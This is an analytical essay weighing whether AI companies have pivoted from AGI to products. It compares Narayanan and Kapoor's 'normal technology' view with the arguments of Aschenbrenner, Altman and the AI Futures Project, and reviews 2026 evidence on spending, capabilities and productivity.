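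Epoch AI now estimates capital spending on AI at close to a trillion dollars a year, about what companies were planning to spend in total when the essay appeared. Anthropic alone has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over those twelve months and would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover the full commitment, so the company is counting on enormous further growth.

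### Three readings

One could read this in at least three ways. Perhaps products have replaced the older aim, and the talk of superintelligence is left over from an earlier period or just advertising. Perhaps the companies want AGI as much as ever and sell products to pay for it. Or perhaps the two aims have merged, because an agent that can do a customer's programming can also do much of the work of building the next agent.

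If products had replaced the older aim, one would expect companies to cut research that customers don't pay for and to stop founding superintelligence labs. If products are meant to fund that aim, companies should sell profitable products even when those have no research value, and put the proceeds into research. If the two aims have merged, companies should concentrate on products that they also use in their own research, and care less about the rest.

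Budgets are weak evidence for choosing between these readings. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing to serve its customers. The research spending is high for a company with $4.5 billion in revenue, but a company that only wanted sales might have had much the same budget, because a better model is a better product. Drug companies also spend heavily on research to develop products they can sell. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent several times their revenue on research computing in parts of 2025, which could equally reflect ambition or the cost of catching up.

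Spending on hardware also doesn't show whether the companies have pivoted to products, because a company can use the same data center to train models or to serve customers. Some of the spending is clearly for existing customers. For example, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at well above the long-term price.

GameBusiness.jp reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned, so investors have to cover about half its costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, also relays a report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic is much closer to covering its own costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth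 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges tied to matching employees' donations.

Anthropic's choice of products is more revealing. The company has no video app, it promised in February 2026 to keep advertisements out of Claude, and its most successful product is a coding agent that its own engineers use to build its models. This is what one would expect if building products and building more powerful AI had become a single aim.

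OpenAI's products fit the merged reading only in part. Codex, its coding agent, does fit, and Altman told Stratechery that he would rather charge a lot for "a really great automated software engineer" than make dimes from advertising. But OpenAI has also taken up advertising and shopping, which do nothing for AI research, so the natural explanation is that they help pay for it. When Altman put Simo in charge of applications in 2025, he said it would let him spend more of his time on research, computing and safety, which suggests that he cares more about those than about applications.

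The evidence gives least support to the idea that products replaced the older aim. A cynic could dismiss the companies' statements, but the idea is still hard to reconcile with Meta and Microsoft setting up superintelligence labs after the supposed pivot, or with Anthropic telling investors that its future depends on automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor's more careful sentence, that OpenAI was coming to resemble "a regular product company", has proved more accurate than their title. OpenAI now resembles one in its advertising, its shopping features and its pursuit of a competitor's customers.

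The merged aims of selling products and advancing AI research can also conflict again. Chips serving customers aren't available for experiments, and a company may consider a model good enough to transform its research too dangerous, or too valuable, to sell. Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos and waited about two months before selling it.

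## Replies from those who expect scaling to deliver

Scaling proponents expect continued scaling and related improvements to bring very general AI and large economic effects soon. They think that, across the whole economy, better models will remove most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company that hopes to automate its own research likewise has less reason to worry about the faults of today's models.

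Direct replies to the August essay are scarce, and the clearest are readers' comments under it. The better-known opposing arguments come from other texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Sam Altman made theirs before the essay appeared, and the AI Futures Project was answering a longer statement that Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2025. Ten days after the essay, in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Arvind Narayanan's Makes AI Sound Normal* (2024), Liron Shapira disputed Narayanan's view of AI as a commodity rather than a superintelligent god, but he was reacting to an interview.

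### A reply to the July version

Mowshowitz (2024) came closest to a direct reply in *AI #73*, which answered Narayanan's July post a month before the thesis was published. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were right to concentrate on models, because they lacked the big technology companies' connections and so were poorly suited to racing for early revenue, and because a smart enough model would make the products easy to build later. As an example he gave Artifacts, which displays and runs what Claude makes beside the chat, and he guessed that it had taken Anthropic very little time to build. He also defended Google and Microsoft for launching early, because they had learned from it and gathered data while Apple had shipped nothing.

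Mowshowitz was right to doubt Apple, which then had to postpone its new Siri. Artifacts is a fair example too, but an easy one, since a user who gets a broken page can ask for another. He also conceded that a better model matters little on the margin for most businesses, that reliability matters, and that he would want robust testing before trusting an agent. He disagrees with Narayanan mostly about the order of work. A company with patient investors can sensibly build the model first even if all five obstacles are real.

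### Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much more ambitious case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He estimated that "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown between 30,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expected roughly another 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027. On that basis he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, his definition of AGI.

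Aschenbrenner's argument about products concerns what he calls unhobbling, which means any change that lets a model use ability it already has, such as giving it tools or memory. Even a clever person would do badly on a hard maths problem if they had to answer immediately. Early LLMs had the same limitation, and they improved a great deal when developers let them write out their steps. Aschenbrenner cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which the GPT-4 base model succeeded at 5% of a set of agent tasks. This rose to 20% with the extra training GPT-4 had at release, and to nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software.

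He thought models still lacked three things. They lacked background on the company they worked for, so GPT-4 was like a bright new hire five minutes after arriving. They couldn't think for long. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute uses 240,000 in a 40-hour week, while the models of the day could use only hundreds coherently. And they couldn't operate a computer as people do. A model with all three would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, reads its documents, messages its colleagues and works alone for weeks to finish a project.

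From this he argued that the economic value of AI could jump suddenly, which he called a "sonic boom". Models that fall short of the drop-in worker need a lot of tedious integration, because companies have to change how they work and build software around them. The drop-in worker needs much less, since companies already know how to take on remote staff. If integrating the weaker models takes longer than unhobbling, the drop-in worker will arrive before companies have finished, and the jump will follow.

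Aschenbrenner accepts that integration was a problem for the models of 2024, but he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether it will last. Their views still overlap, because much unhobbling is product work, such as connecting the model to a company's documents and tools and giving it a memory. Aschenbrenner expects AI developers to do most of this work once for everybody, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have to repeat it for each use and each organisation.

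In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler says he is 85% sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that people can install and treat as a knowledge worker, meets his definition of AGI. He had always expected AGI to come from a product instead of a change in the model. If he is right, the example supports both Aschenbrenner's prediction of what would arrive and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what was missing. But this is one blogger's impression, with no measurements of the work Claude Tag does.

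Narayanan and Kapoor had two answers to arguments like Aschenbrenner's. The first, *AI scaling myths*, also dates from June 2024 and disputes the extrapolation from past scaling. They argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but not which new abilities it will gain. They also thought companies were running out of good training data and that demand for cheap models was pushing them to build smaller ones. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

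Aschenbrenner had also worried about a shortage of data, and said there was a real chance that progress would stall. But he guessed that companies would get round the shortage by having models practise on problems and learn from the results, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that method to work only in exceptional cases. Aschenbrenner's guess was better, because companies have since trained models this way on mathematics and programming with great success. The claim about "scaling alone" may still be right if it means only bigger models and more text, but it misled anyone who took it as a forecast of a slowdown.

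Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer holds up better. In a 2025 passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they consider the idea that building applications will take less and less effort until AGI requires none. They accept that this has happened in translation and games, but deny that it has happened where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the task. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to test each version on the road before they could safely let it drive more widely.

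A drop-in worker might face the same delay. A company doesn't give a new accountant control of its bank account on the first day, and it would presumably want a record of good work before giving an agent the same control. The delay could be shorter for an AI than for a person, since every copy of a model can share one record. But it could also recur, because AI companies replace their models several times a year and a new model may fail in new ways.

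### Building for the next model

Altman gave start-ups a blunter version of the argument in April 2024, when he and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, appeared on the podcast *20VC*. He said a start-up can either assume that models will stay much as they are and build many small things to make up for their faults, or assume that models will keep improving at the same pace. He thought nearly everyone should choose the second, and warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" the rest just by doing its job. Lightcap suggested asking founders whether a model a hundred times better would excite them.

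On this view, designing carefully around a model's present weakness can waste money. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, or around 1,500 words, so developers who wanted it to work on a long contract had to write software to split the contract into pieces. Aschenbrenner records that GPT-4 could take 32,000 tokens at its release and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take over a million. These larger limits made most of the splitting unnecessary. If a company spends six months building a workaround and a new model removes the weakness three months later, the company gets only three months of use from it.

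Altman sells models, so he has an interest in persuading customers to count on better ones. But Kapoor and colleagues' own experiment gives him some support, since simply retrying did about as well as using elaborate agents designed to correct the model's mistakes.

The advice applies less well to other kinds of product work. A spending limit, an undo button or a rule about who may read which emails is still useful when the model improves. People may need such controls more, because they will give the model bigger jobs. A company that sells them could easily pass Lightcap's test. Narayanan and Kapoor count both kinds of work as product design, but Altman's warning is only about the first.

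This reply also depends on the next model fixing the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer by citing the Princeton reliability measurements, which suggest that a start-up that began waiting in 2024 for an agent it could leave unsupervised would still have been waiting in spring 2026.

### The reply to the longer essay

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their full theory in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that later gave their newsletter its name. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of applications, and people's adoption of them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

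The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its reply later that year. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

The AI Futures Project first argues that general, human-like AI is easy to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that these are outdated examples from the 2010s. A hospital that wanted such a tool had to hold meetings, pay millions and train its staff, whereas a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is wrong with it.

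In its reply, the AI Futures Project cites high rates of AI use at work. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In separate surveys, 62% of programmers already used AI for coding, and 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. Many people use AI at work without their employer's approval. The project concludes that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious.

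Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures like these. They pointed to a study which found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study's estimate of the resulting gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range fit a simple formula:

gain in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain per hour of use

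with a gain of 25% in each hour. At that rate, people would have to use AI for a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%. A count of users leaves out both terms on the right, so the percentages of doctors and lawyers say little about the economic effect. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a single session could supply a president's tariff rates. This is true of a few decisions, but most work isn't like that.

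The claim about bold users holds best in fields like software, where they can take business from cautious ones, and is weaker in fields like medical devices, where a regulator stops everyone. Doctors' use of ChatGPT is also a less clear counterexample than it seems, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion can ignore it, while a sepsis alarm is supposed to work when nobody else has noticed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption for uses like the sepsis alarm.

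The argument about AI companies is much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. The AI Futures Project says the users who matter most to its scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, have skilled staff and can use a new model as soon as it exists. If AI speeds up their research, slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't stop these companies from building very powerful systems. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024. He accepted that regulation could delay AI in medicine and law, but thought that automating AI research would be "enough" to start the feedback loop.

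The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to overcome the remaining bottlenecks between the laboratory and the rest of the world, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That assumes a lot, because officials can refuse good advice and factories take time to refit. The group admits that industry presents more barriers, especially in work that needs robots, but doesn't think they will last long.

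Narayanan and Kapoor's answer has shifted. In September 2025, they maintained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also conceded that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made "eerily accurate" technical predictions in 2021, though he had been mostly wrong about social effects.

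Narayanan (2026) qualified the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the machine learning conference ICML. He said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

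The exception is a large concession, because the two sides disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement. It is also hard to apply. The AI Futures Project says its forecast contains no discontinuity, only a curve that gets very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. If AI research sped up tenfold over three years, Narayanan could call that either a discontinuity or a steep but normal trend.

### Fast progress and slow productivity

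Capability has risen faster in 2026 than Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts suggested. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup it scored 70.3%. The 30-point difference illustrates unhobbling, and also shows how much a model's performance can still depend on the software around it.

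In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no reason for human performance to be the limit of what is possible.

The forecasting prediction has barely survived so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, on questions that weren't all geopolitical. A year or so earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The other prediction looks worse, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute whether this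 counts, since giving to charity costs donors money but isn't obviously against their interests.

Software provides the best evidence that AI can also do large jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a team a year or two, and put the AI bill at about $120,000.

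These projects come close to Aschenbrenner's picture of a worker who goes away and finishes something big. But rewriting a program suits an agent unusually well. Unlike most office work, it starts with a working version that already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. No model met the standard the staff expect of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and chose their own output over better work by people.

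The tasks come from one research group, and a system that scores 82% on them may still save its staff a lot of time. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a drop-in worker already exists. The faults in research also matter for recursive self-improvement, because a system that can't tell its own weak work from better work needs a person to judge that work. Anthropic has warned investors that its AI may soon dramatically speed up AI progress, but that wouldn't require such independence, since AI can make human researchers much faster without replacing them.

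AI's effect on the economy is still small. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, so they don't show whether AI helps people produce more. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Weak productivity figures in 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a decade or more, but they also fit Aschenbrenner's theory, which predicts modest gains until the drop-in worker exists, followed by a jump. The figures therefore can't settle the dispute between them. They count against the AI Futures Project's suggestion that AI is already so easy to adopt that organisations hardly slow it down, since more than a billion people now use these tools and the gains are still hard to find.
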